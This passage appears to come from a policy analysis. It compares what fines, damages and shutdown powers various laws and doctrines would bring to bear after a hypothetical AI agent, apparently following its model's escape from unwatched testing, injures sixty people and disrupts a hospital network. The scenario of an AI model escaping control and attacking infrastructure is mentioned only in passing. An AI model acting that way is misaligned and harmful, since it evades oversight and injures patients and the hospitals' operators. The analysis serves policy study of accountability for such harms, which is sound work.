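| FRONTIER Act | Up to $20 million, at $1 million a day | Nothing under the act | The Commerce Secretary can halt it, even for internal use |
| Negligence | None | Up to about $1 billion, if they prove carelessness | Only if a judge grants an injunction |
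| Strict liability, if a court applies it | None | Up to about $1 billion, without proof of carelessness | Same as for negligence |
| Strict liability under the model state bill | Civil penalties | Possibly the whole $2 billion | Same as for negligence |

The SB 53 fine could be larger if a court treated each unwatched test as a separate violation, but there would be no fine if the developer had never promised to watch the tests.

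The $1 billion figure for negligence covers the patients' injuries, the damage to the hospitals' property and the revenue the hospitals lost because of that damage. The clinics and suppliers lost only income, so in most states they would recover nothing. If a judge decided that wiping data or disabling a computer does not damage property, the hospitals might have no claim for most of their losses, and the patients' $120 million would make up most of the remaining total.

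A court that applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would probably make the same distinction, since that doctrine concerns physical harm. Tech Policy Press argued after the Hugging Face break-in that the doctrine already provides a rule for who should pay when models cause harm. However, the clinics and suppliers would recover nothing under it.

If an AI agent injured sixty people and disrupted a hospital network, and clinics lost revenue as a result, the Future of Life Institute's model bill might let the clinics recover that revenue. Sixty injuries fall well short of the bill's threshold of 500 serious injuries, but it also counts "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" as catastrophic harm, which should include disruption of a hospital network. Developers would be liable for "all catastrophic harm", so the clinics could argue that their lost revenue was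 part of the disruption. A judge might still limit recovery to the people and hospitals that the agent harmed directly.

Only the FRONTIER Act would let an official stop the model quickly, through a provisional order that the Secretary could issue the same day. The attack would be good evidence of a present catastrophic risk, since it seriously injured more than 50 people. If it had injured only 50, the developer could argue that the incident was not a catastrophe, because the clear property damage was only $180 million. The Secretary would answer that the bill's definition of property includes intangible property and excludes only a fall in the value of shares, so lost revenue might count too.

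The broken promise would cost the developer far more in court than in fines. If the promise raised the plaintiffs' chance of proving negligence from 30% to 60%, the developer's expected damages would rise from $300 million to $600 million. The extra $300 million is 300 times the SB 53 fine and 15 times the largest FRONTIER Act fine. The framework would therefore give the developer a strong reason to watch its tests, mainly because victims could use the framework as evidence.

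The same figures show why a developer might use vague wording instead of making the promise. It would avoid the fine, and the plaintiffs' chance of winning would stay at 30%, saving the developer about $300 million on average if this disaster happened. A federal rule requiring a person to watch such tests would remove that choice.

Strict liability would also make vague wording less useful to the developer. The plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, so the lack of a promise would not weaken their claim for compensation. The developer would still have a reason to conceal its model's escape, since it would owe nothing if nobody could trace the attack to the model.
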